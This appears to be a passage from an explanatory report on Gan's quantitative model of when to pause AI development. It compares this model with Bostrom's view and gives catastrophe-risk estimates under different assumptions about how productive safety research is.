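Gan is less enthusiastic than Bostrom about pausing late. In the main scenario, it is best to do the extra safety research at the start, because what researchers learn then protects people from every later system. A later pause is better if, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then about nine months in, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent. Waiting too long is dangerous because three-quarters of the total hazard at full speed comes in the last three months.

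Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan chose a value that would make a year's pause cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. If research is half as productive as that, keeping the hazard below the limit takes 25 months of delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. If research achieves nothing, a rule that slowed development by reserving most computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems.
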